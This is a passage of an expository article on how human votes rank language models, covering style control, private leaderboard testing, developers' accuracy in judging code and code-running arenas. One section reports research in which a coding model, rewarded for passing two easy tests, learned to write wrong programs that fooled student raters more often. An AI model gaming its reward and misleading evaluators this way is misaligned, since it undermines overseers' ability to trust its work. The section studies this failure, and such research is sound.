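An analyst can't remove these influences from the votes, but can estimate how large some of them are and adjust the ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method, called style control, to the arena in August 2024. They measured four features of each reply: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each vote, they then calculated how much the two replies differed on each feature. For length, the difference is

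z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost equally long, so z is only 0.02 in favour of the longer one. Replies of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but z is 0.33.

The differences enter the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms. In logarithms, with *a* and *b* as the models' strengths, the formula becomes

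ln [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = ln a − ln b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each γ (gamma) measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning. The computer estimates the strengths and the gammas together, so *a* and *b* now describe how the models would perform if their replies had the same style.

Suppose A and B meet 300 times. In 200 comparisons A's reply is three times as long as B's, and in the other 100 the replies are equally long:

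| | Comparisons | Wins for A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's reply three times as long (z = 0.5) | 200 | 130 | 1.86 |
| Replies equally long (z = 0) | 100 | 45 | 0.82 |
| All | 300 | 175 | 1.40 |

Without style control, A's strength is 1.40 times B's, a lead of 58 points. With control for length, the strengths are fitted to the result at equal length, so A's strength is 0.82 times B's and B leads by 35 points. The extra length raised A's odds from 0.82 to 1.86, which gives a γ of 1.64. On a real leaderboard, each γ is the same for all models, so the analyst can use votes on other models to adjust the score of a model that always writes long replies.

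When Li and colleagues applied the method, length had by far the largest effect. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

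Analysts still have to choose which features to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also adjusts for loading time. A feature's effect may also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena made the standard Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

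### Is style part of quality?

The main objection to style control is that people may be right to care about style. Headings help a reader find things, and a longer answer may be more complete. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other feature, and their comments suggest that many wanted longer answers. At least 24 percent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at some point, while 7 percent asked for a shorter one. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write both longer and better answers, and style control can then take away credit it deserves.

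Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for style brought their arena rankings closer to the results of seven benchmarks with correct answers, as it should if style only distracted voters. For example, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models, was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the features. The correlation after adjusting for formatting was lower on all seven benchmarks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that the adjustment made the rankings worse.

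Style control is still a useful check. A developer can make a chatbot use more bold text without making its answers more accurate, and the adjusted ranking shows how well a model does without that help. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which seems right because neither is the true measure of quality. To find out how much of the effect is bias, researchers would have to show people the same content in randomly chosen formats.

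### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased model variants and could choose to publish only the best one's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

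Picking the best score exaggerates a model's strength even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains random error and the highest probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of ten identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from the noise.

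The operators had a better argument about the size of the effect. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and elsewhere about 50 for twenty, although more variants should give a larger gain. The result also depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ, as LMArena pointed out.

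New votes remove luck, but not an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. LMArena argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, but if the winning variant is merely longer or friendlier, new voters will like it for the same reasons. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that an arena statement quoted by Willison (2025) described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the arena.

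Singh and colleagues also objected that companies with many models on the arena receive more of its data, which they can use for training. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture with 70 percent arena data raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much on the arena.

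#### The rules in 2026

The operators adopted some of the critics' proposals but not the most important one, which was to require companies to publish every score. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many variants they can test.

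Arena has changed how it presents the scores. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, but it doesn't say how many are enough. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

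Arena's rules now also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score before the full public release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the versions differ.

### Ordinary users' votes on specialist answers

Ordinary users' votes on medical or legal answers are good evidence of which answers people find clear and convincing, but weak evidence of which are correct. Votes can still reveal a large difference between models, since Chatbot Arena's crowd and the experts ranked GPT-4-Turbo and its weaker opponents in the same order.

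Users may rely more on appearance when a subject is hard to check. On Compar:IA, a standard difference in bold text raised a response's odds of winning by about 44 percent for questions about law and 36 percent for health, compared with 22 percent overall. But the estimates for single subjects are uncertain, and the figure for education was only 15 percent.

In November 2025, Arena introduced rankings for difficult "expert" prompts and for fields such as medicine and law. It selects votes by the content of the prompt rather than the voter's expertise, so a vote in the medical category may come from a doctor or a patient.

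Using experts as raters instead of the public helps, but the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study also seemed to favour longer documents, and the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer answers. The model those clinicians liked best, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on safety in 18.0 percent of its ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the runner-up. The two models didn't answer the same set of questions, so this doesn't prove that the favourite was more dangerous, but the preference ranking alone would not have revealed the safety failures. An organisation choosing a model for medical or legal work should therefore have qualified people check each answer for errors, and report how often each model makes serious errors alongside the votes.

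## Judging code by reading it

Programs are easier than legal briefs to check against an outside standard, because a researcher can run a program and compare the result with the right answer. Researchers can therefore measure how often people choose the worse of two programs and see which faults they miss.

### What a reader has to work out

A rater who doesn't run a program has to keep track of every value as the program changes it. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of how programmers read code, distinguishes control flow, the order in which a program's steps run, from data flow, the way values pass from one step to another. Loops and branches make control flow visible on the page, but the layout doesn't highlight data flow, so it can be hard to work out. If line 3 stores a price without tax and line 60 adds that price to a bill, the reader has to remember at line 60 that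 the price excludes tax.

Long programs make this worse, because the code that serves one purpose may be scattered. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warn that programmers can misunderstand a program when they rely on purely local clues. Each part may look sensible on its own even though the parts don't fit together.

The reader also has to decide which inputs to imagine. Code that handles a typical online order may fail when the basket is empty or the customer has no surname. The fault is often a missing check, which is harder to notice than a wrong line. Most programs also call library functions, which are ready-made pieces of code. The reader sees only the function's name and has to know how the function behaves.

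Suppose somebody asks for a Python function that returns the *n* most recent messages from a list, where *n* can be zero or more. A phone will use it to decide how many messages to preview on the locked screen. The list runs from oldest to newest, and two models reply with these functions:

```python
# Model A
def latest(messages, n):
    return messages[-n:]

# Model B
def latest(messages, n):
    start = max(len(messages) - n, 0)
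    return messages[start:]
```

In Python, `messages[-2:]` means everything from the second-last message onwards. Model B instead calculates the starting position by subtracting *n* from the length of the list, and uses zero if the answer is negative (Python counts positions from zero). With three messages in the list, the functions return the following:

| n | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The last two messages | The last two messages |
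| 3 | All three | All three |
| 5 | All three | All three |
| 0 | All three | None |

Minus zero is zero, so when *n* is 0, model A's function returns everything from the start of the list. A user who sets the number of previews to zero for privacy will see every message on the lock screen.

A rater could easily prefer model A's function, which is shorter and looks more elegant. To find the fault, the rater has to think to try zero and know what Python does with it. Running the code helps only if the rater tries zero, since both functions pass tests with 2, 3 or 5.

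Experienced programmers can make this kind of mistake too. *Expert Programming Knowledge* reviews the theory that they understand code by matching it to general patterns stored in memory. A programmer who has seen `messages[-n:]` many times may recognise it as "the last *n* items" and read on. In the 1980s, Beth Adelson found that experts did better than novices on typical tasks with well-written code, but novices sometimes did better on unusual tasks.

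### The studies usually cited

Zhuo and colleagues, who built the arena that runs code for its users, write that people often misjudge whether code is correct if they don't run it. The three studies they cite support this claim only indirectly.

*An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding* (Détienne and Soloway, 1990), the oldest of these papers, describes what happens when a reader's expectations about a program fail. The reader may have no expectation of what the code should do, an expectation that clashes with the code, or one that isn't specific enough. Each failure calls for an additional strategy, such as concrete simulation, in which the reader works through the code with actual values. This supports the idea that reading code sometimes requires running it mentally. But the paper is about how people understand programs, and it doesn't establish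 how often they judge them wrongly.

*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the exam answers of students who had completed one semester of programming. Some questions asked students to trace code, which means working out by hand how it changes values. Others asked them to explain code in plain English or to write it. Students who were better at tracing or explaining code also tended to be better at writing it. Scores for tracing loops and explaining code together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in writing scores. The results show that beginners differ in these skills, but the study didn't compare judgements made with and without running the code.

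The sample was also small. In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to repeat the analysis mainly because they thought the original had too few students to support strong conclusions about how the skills are related.

The study most relevant to the claim that people misjudge code they haven't run is by Hassan, Zeng and Zilles (2024). It examined how novices understand code by running it and by using debuggers, which are tools that pause a program so that the user can inspect its values. However, its participants were also beginners, and understanding one piece of code is a different task from choosing between two. The claim is plausible, but a study that asked working developers to compare programs would be better evidence of how well they do it.

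### How often developers choose the better program

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. Their raters were 18 software developers, two thirds of them with computer science degrees and nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. For 1,219 of the pairs, the researchers had their own evidence of which program was better:

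| Quality | Pairs | How the researchers identified the better program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | It was a correct solution written by a person, and the other failed a test |
| Efficiency | 352 | It used fewer processor instructions on a demanding input |
| Security | 207 | An automatic code checker found a vulnerability only in the other program |

The researchers left out pairs without a clear winner and removed comments from the code. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. A judgement took 7.8 minutes on average. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes, while judging efficiency or security took about 9.

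The majority scored 84.9 percent for correctness, 74.9 percent for efficiency and 59.7 percent for security. These aren't simply the shares of right answers, because Liu and colleagues gave half a point for every tie. They also report how far each score would move if ties counted as entirely right or entirely wrong, so the ties can be separated out. For correctness, the score would move by 9.4 points in either direction, so 18.8 percent of the pairs were ties. Taking away the 9.4 points that came from ties leaves 75.5 percent right answers. The same calculation for all three qualities gives:

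| | Right | Tie | Wrong | Published score | Right when the majority chose a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 59.7% | 87% |

Developers scored only slightly better than chance on security because they saw no difference in three quarters of the pairs. They hardly ever preferred the vulnerable program. When they did choose a winner, they were right 87 percent of the time, although this figure comes from only about 54 pairs and the true rate could plausibly be from 76 to 94 percent.

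The developers scored better on efficiency than on security but gave far more wrong answers. They declared few ties and chose the slower program in a fifth of all pairs. Wrong choices do more harm than missed differences, because they count in favour of the worse program instead of just adding an unhelpful tie. Efficiency is therefore a bigger concern than security, despite its better published score. Measuring the running time is safer than asking people to estimate it.

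#### Confidence

The developers' confidence ratings would not have identified the doubtful pairs. The developers could report low confidence but never did. For security, they reported high confidence in 80.8 percent of cases and very high confidence in the rest, even though most of their answers were ties that missed a known vulnerability. A tie in this study therefore usually meant that the developers believed the programs were equally secure, not that they felt unable to judge.

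Some of those ties may have been reasonable. An automatic checker flags risky code whether or not an attacker could reach it, and a developer may consider the risk irrelevant in a short program. The efficiency results also depend on the researchers' choice of input. In one pair, a program that looked for duplicates in a list made unnecessary copies of the list but stopped at the first duplicate. Such a program is fast if there is a duplicate near the beginning and slow if there are none. A developer who imagined a list without duplicates could reasonably have preferred the other program.

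#### What the developers missed

In the pairs they got wrong, developers made mistakes both in reading the instructions and in comparing the programs. One task was to split text at spaces or commas and count certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case" in the instructions. In another pair, one program failed when the input was zero, but the developers couldn't tell the two programs apart.

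Judging a third pair required knowledge of libraries. Both programs looked up information about a running process using a number supplied by the user. One used the Python function `os.popen`, which passes its text to the computer's command interpreter. If an attacker enters a command to delete files instead of a number, the interpreter may run it. The other program used `subprocess.run` in a way that treats the same text only as data. All three developers chose the program with `os.popen`, so a majority vote did not correct the error.

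The developers did well on some subtle differences. In a task about palindromes, the two programs differed only in the direction in which one loop searched, and the developers consistently chose the correct program. Liu and colleagues suggest that people follow a program's overall logic well but can overlook details such as edge cases.

Removing the comments may also have made the task easier. AI-written code often comes with confident explanations of what each line does, and these can make a faulty program seem right. When the researchers put the comments back, one AI judge's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0 to 59.1 percent and another's from 59.5 to 53.3 percent. People might be misled in the same way, but the researchers tested this only on AI judges.

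#### What the accuracy figures apply to

The 93 percent figure for correctness is probably too high for raters who only read the code. Developers mentioned in their notes that manual testing can establish whether a program is correct, so some may have run the code. The developers found efficiency and security harder to assess without specialist knowledge.

The figure is also the accuracy of a panel of three. If each developer had chosen the correct program 84 percent of the time, with independent mistakes and no ties, the majority would have been right about 93 percent of the time. If all three tended to make the same mistakes, as they did with the lower-case letters, a single developer would have been nearly as accurate as the panel. Accuracy should therefore be somewhat lower in an arena with one voter per pair, even if its voters are equally skilled and take just as long.

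Few arena voters are likely to take that long. Three judgements of 7.8 minutes each take 23.4 minutes per pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. At $60 an hour, a more realistic rate for an experienced developer, each pair would cost about $23. Collecting the 731 decisive judgements needed to confirm a true share of 56 percent would take about 95 hours, plus the time spent on ties.

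CodePrefBench also compared the developers with AI models from 2024. The best models scored 69 percent for correctness, well below the developers, but 81 percent for efficiency and over 99 percent for security. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Wrong programs that pass the rater's checks

A rater can look for obvious faults and try a few inputs, but some wrong programs have no obvious faults and work on simple inputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training favours such programs.

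The researchers recruited ten university students in computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. The students saw a difficult programming problem and one AI-written solution, and had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. The task tested more than reading and was not a pairwise comparison, but the students had advantages that many arena voters lack. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test in the original problem set, which had an average of 34 tests per problem.

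In a pilot, the researchers noticed that students relied on simple tests and wrote an average of 2.4 per program. They used this to imitate human approval during training. A small coding model received a reward whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The students then judged programs from before and after this training without knowing which was which:

| | Before training | After training |
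|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row covers only problems that the model failed both before and after training. The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' verdicts were wrong 45.7 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

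Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten made more mistakes than before, but with so few people the statistical evidence is fairly weak. The payment scheme also discouraged students from saying they were unsure, so some verdicts may have been guesses.

Changes in the programs are a better explanation. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated loops and branches, so students found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the original tests, while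 the earlier model's passed 58.3 percent. The student accepted the trained model's program but easily found the fault in the earlier model's because its code was clearly organised.

Students also looked for familiar warning signs, such as a line that might read past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these recognisable mistakes. A rater who treats the absence of common errors as evidence that a program is correct will therefore overrate a model that has learned to avoid only those errors.

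Wen and colleagues also found that two students' verdicts correlated more closely with each other (0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than a student's verdict did with whether the program was correct (0.49). Whether the program passed the two easiest tests predicted a student's verdict better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59.

#### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study and argue that flaws in the training may have caused much of the effect. For the programming problems, the set-up cut off the end of roughly a third of the task descriptions before the model saw them. It also limited each answer to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that people find hard to read.

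Chandna and colleagues reran another of the study's experiments, in which a model answered questions about long stories. In the original experiment, training had made the answers more persuasive but no more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues gave the models the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, training made the answers more accurate. They didn't rerun the full programming experiment or repeat any of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice.

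These objections weaken the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The programming experiment was already limited evidence for that claim, because the reward came from two tests rather than human votes. The objections have less effect on the evidence about human judgement. Whatever caused the model to write the wrong programs, experienced students with ten minutes and the ability to run code accepted almost 30 percent of them before the training and nearly half after it.

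### When both programs work

Two correct programs can still differ in ways that matter to the people who will maintain them. Liu and colleagues asked developers simply which of two programs they would use. For each of 309 programming tasks, they had one model write several solutions and selected the two whose text differed most. They collected three judgements per pair and kept the 145 pairs on which the developers' preferences didn't conflict. More than half of the tasks produced no usable common preference, because of disagreements or ties.

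In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of preference on a larger scale. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair were supposed to solve the problem, and they differed mainly in one of four respects: how many comments they had, how far they were divided into small functions (modularity), how much time or memory they needed (complexity), or how easy they were to read.

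The 73 raters had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To take part, they had to correctly identify the relevant difference in all eight pairs of a qualifying test. In the main task, a label described how the two programs differed, for example "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". The raters then marked which program they would prefer in their daily work, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale had no neutral answer, so some slight preferences may be guesses.

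Three experts judged each pair. In a pilot, they got through about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study took about ten times as long because they had to check whether code was correct, while the experts only had to say which of two working programs they preferred.

The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance between two experts' answers to the same pair:

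| Difference between the programs | Average distance between two answers |
|---|---|
| Comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

For comparison, two people choosing among the six answers at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. By this standard, one expert's view on comments gave almost no indication of another's view on the same pair. The experts agreed most on readability, but still differed considerably.

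A small distance doesn't necessarily mean that experts preferred the same program. If two people choose at random between "slightly prefer A" and "slightly prefer B", their answers will be only half a point apart on average, but they will prefer different programs half the time. The experts' answers on readability could therefore be more similar partly because their opinions were milder.

Mokhova and colleagues didn't calculate an agreement coefficient such as kappa because they thought it inappropriate to look for a single right answer in matters of taste. But a coefficient doesn't require a right answer, and it would make the four kinds of difference easier to compare.

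The distances also don't show how much of the disagreement is stable taste, which a company could adapt its coding assistant to. Analysing each expert's answers separately and showing some pairs twice would help to find out.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. The researchers looked closely at 20 of the complexity pairs and found that some judgements depended on assumptions that weren't in the task. One program might be faster on typical inputs and the other safer in the worst case. Two experts with the same taste can then choose differently if one imagines a small personal script and the other imagines a busy payment system. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers confirmed that project and company requirements influence all four qualities.

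The way the researchers made the pairs could also have affected preferences. For comments and modularity, they took an existing program and had an AI model write the contrasting version. They checked the results by hand to remove other differences in style, but small ones may have remained. For complexity and readability, people had written both programs.

An organiser can reduce disagreement caused by different assumptions if the prompt describes the project, including who will maintain the code and how much data it has to handle. In training data, it is better to record preferences between working programs separately from judgements of correctness, so that a developer's preference for long comments isn't read as a claim that the other program is broken.

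## Judging code by running it

A rater who runs two programs can see what they do instead of working it out by reading the code. This should make judging easier, but most of the evidence that it leads to better votes comes from automated judges. Many people also run a program for only a few seconds, which is too short to find much beyond obvious faults.

### How BigCodeArena works

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena by adding code execution to the software behind Chatbot Arena. A user asks for a program, such as a simulation of bouncing balls, and two anonymous models each write one. The site finds the code in each reply, identifies the language and installs the libraries it needs. It then runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain faulty or malicious code. Limits on time and memory stop endless loops.

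Once both programs have run, the site displays the results side by side. A web page or game appears in a window where the user can click and type, and a calculation appears as text, a chart or an error message. The user can also read the code, change it and run the changed version. The user votes with one of the usual four answers (A, B, tie or both bad), and the ranking counts a vote of "tie" or "both bad" as half a win.

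In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. They came from just over 500 internet addresses, an average of about 28 conversations each, so a few enthusiasts may have had a large influence. Zhuo and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. Web design was the most common subject, at 36 percent of prompts, followed by problem solving at 23 percent and games at 16 percent.

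The site also records what users do with web pages and games. Of 5,557 recorded interactions, 72 percent lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5 percent lasted more than two minutes. The developers who judged programs for CodePrefBench took 7.8 minutes on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because the recordings track clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and resizing, and may miss time that users spent reading the code. Thirty seconds is enough to choose between two pages when one is blank, but not to find out whether a booking system lets two people reserve the same seat.

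In one recorded session, a user asked for an app to plan virtual events. The user picked a date, filled in a time and a video link, and created a test event. The user then called the design boring, asked for emojis and exciting colours, created a more detailed event and checked that it appeared in the list. The user tested the app only in ways its designer would expect. The vote may have depended as much on the colours as on whether the app worked.

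### The check of 470 votes

Zhuo and colleagues asked two experts, each with more than five years of programming experience, to judge 470 of the comparisons again. The experts didn't know how the original user had voted. They had to run all the code and try out the results, and had up to ten minutes per comparison.

The paper reports both raw agreement and kappa. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the level of chance agreement behind each pair of figures:

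pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ).

| Judges | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original voter and first expert | 80.4% | 0.61 | 50% |
| Original voter and second expert | 86.0% | 0.72 | 50% |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 | 49% |

The paper gives no rule for ties in this check, but chance agreement near 50 percent suggests that it left them out. If 30 percent of the answers had been ties and the rest had split evenly between A and B, chance agreement would have been about 34 percent. Even 10 percent ties would have lowered it to about 42 percent.

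BigCodeArena does not state how it treats ties, which affects how impressive its agreement figures are. In the MT-Bench study of ordinary chat, agreement was just over 80 percent without ties but about 65 percent with them. If BigCodeArena's figures also exclude ties, people who run code agree about as often as people who read chat replies.

The check shows that a quick voter and a careful expert usually pick the same program when both have seen it run, which is evidence of reliability. Nobody in the check judged the code without running it, so it can't show that running the code helped. Nobody tested whether the preferred program was correct, either. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to interaction. For example, two programs may both run but respond differently to a wrong input, and only a rater who enters one will notice.

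### Automated judges with and without the output

Zhuo and colleagues compared judgements made with and without execution, but the judges were AI models. For the BigCodeReward benchmark, 15 models tried to predict the human votes, choosing between A, B and a tie. They first saw only the code, then the code with its output, such as text, error messages and screenshots.

Thirteen of the 15 models matched more votes when they saw the output. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 58.7 to 66.2 percent. The other two got much worse; InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3 to 46.8 percent.

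Among the 13 models that improved, the gains also varied with the task, averaging 13.7 percentage points for diagrams, 6.8 for problem solving and 3.4 for web design. A likely reason is that the judges saw only a screenshot of the opening screen, which shows all of a diagram but very little of a website with menus and forms.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 6,858 votes from Code Arena, the company Arena's site for comparing web applications. The votes excluded ties, so guessing would match 50 percent of them, and came only from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the applications. Given only the code, one AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 65.6 percent of the votes. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6 percent, and adding a record of another AI model using each application, with up to 30 actions such as clicking and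 typing, raised it to 69.1 percent. The total gain was about 240 votes. For a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, neither addition made a significant difference.

Some behaviour is hard to judge from screenshots. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that modify web applications, compared its automatic evaluator with human annotators on 300 test runs. The evaluator and annotators gave the same score in 95.0 percent of the 261 runs assessed from screenshots, but in only 38.5 percent of the 39 that required live inspection. The second group is small, and its runs were probably harder in other ways too. Still, if organisers show raters screenshots to save time, the raters are likely to miss faults that appear only in use.

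These results don't show that running code makes human votes more accurate. The AI judges were predicting the votes of people who had already seen the programs run. A judge that sees the same output has more of the evidence those people used, so it should match their votes more often, even if the output misled them. For example, if voters chose a web page because it looked good and missed its broken payment form, a screenshot would help an AI judge predict that mistaken choice.

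Zhuo and colleagues also built AutoCodeArena, which replaces human voters with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of 600 prompts, it compares a model's program with GPT-4.1's, using the results of running both. This is fast enough to keep up with new models, but on BigCodeReward the same judge had matched only 62.2 percent of human votes.

### The missing experiment

It is very plausible that people judge code better when they can run it, since nobody would choose a program that visibly crashes over one that works. Supporting this claim would require an experiment in which people compare the same pairs of programs with and without running them, and none appears to have been published. The size of the benefit and the kinds of code for which it matters are unknown.

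The closest study is *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023). One group checked AI-written code in an editor that continuously displayed the values inside the running program. The other group worked without this display but could still run the code, so the study compared two ways of running a program. All six failures to check the code properly occurred in the group without the display. In three of them, the participant accepted a flawed program, once without running it. In the other three, the participant struggled to inspect the program's values. The difference between the groups wasn't significant in either task.

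The missing experiment would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could use pairs of programs in which the better one is already known from hidden tests. Each rater would judge some pairs by reading the code and others by running it, with pairs assigned at random and the same time limit for both methods. A 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 75 to 85 percent accuracy would require about 330 independent judgements per method, and more if each rater judged many pairs. Researchers should also record ties and confidence, because running the code might mainly turn ties into correct choices, or it might make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

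### Other ways to compare code

In Copilot Arena, an editor add-on by Chi and colleagues, programmers vote by accepting one of two code completions. If they like neither, they keep typing and the add-on records no vote. The median time to a vote was seven seconds, and voters don't run the code first. They know their project better than any hired rater could, but if they later find that the accepted completion doesn't work, their vote doesn't change. The add-on offered nearly 400 suggestions for every vote it collected, so the votes cover only the small share of cases in which a programmer wanted one of the completions.

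WebDev Arena, LMArena's first site for running code, compared web applications built with the Next.js framework. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes its successor, Code Arena. Models on Code Arena work as agents that plan, create and edit files, and run commands over many steps, and the site logs each action. Users try the finished applications and judge their design and whether they work, are easy to use and match the request.

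Code Arena users can watch and explore the applications while the models are still building them. Unlike BigCodeArena users, they can see which model is faster, and this may influence their votes. LMArena stores the waiting time with each vote, so an analyst could at least check for an effect. It also kept the old votes out of Code Arena's new leaderboard because people had cast them under a different system, which is good practice when a procedure changes this much.

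*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the format to data analysis. A user uploads data with a question and selects one model, and the site adds a second. The site hides which is which, though a user who knows the selected model's style may recognise it. The two agents write and run their own code for an average of 12 minutes, and a typical report has 13 pages and ten charts. Users must choose a winner. In four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes.

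| | What the user compares | What runs before the vote | Possible answers | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Short completions in the user's own project | Nothing | Accept either one (accepting neither isn't counted) | 11,604 |
| BigCodeArena | Complete programs | Both programs, shown together | A, B, tie, both bad | 4,731 after filtering |
| Code Arena | Web applications | Both applications, visible during building | A winner or a tie | 6,858 in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, without ties |
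| DSArena | Reports, with the code and files behind them | The agents' own code | A, B | 2,038 |

A DSArena user sees the results of a run but can't easily tell whether the analysis was right, because a chart based on the wrong statistical method looks as good as any other. Among voters who gave reasons, 61 percent said the winner was more complete, 48 percent that it was more accurate and 18 percent that it had better code. Reports with more charts also won more often. Between evenly matched models, with other features held equal, a report with one standard deviation more charts would get about 63 percent of the votes.

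Sun and colleagues had three AI judges assess 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better charts. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5 percent of the 37. This is limited evidence against the users, because with so few pairs the true share could plausibly be between 26 and 57 percent, and no human expert confirmed which report was more correct. It does suggest that correctness had little influence on users' choices when the other report had better charts.

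The kind of task seems to affect a ranking at least as much as whether users run the code. BigCodeArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, where users see code mainly as text, but only 0.50 with WebDev Arena's, where users run the code, as they do in BigCodeArena. When Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena votes on ordinary web pages, the correlation with WebDev Arena rose to 0.68. These figures are rough because each comparison included at most ten models.

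### Test results and written critiques

Raters who can't run a program may still be able to judge examples of what it does. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers three short Python problems. For each problem, the programmers had to find the one correct solution among five offered by an AI assistant. They could run the code whichever version of the assistant they had.

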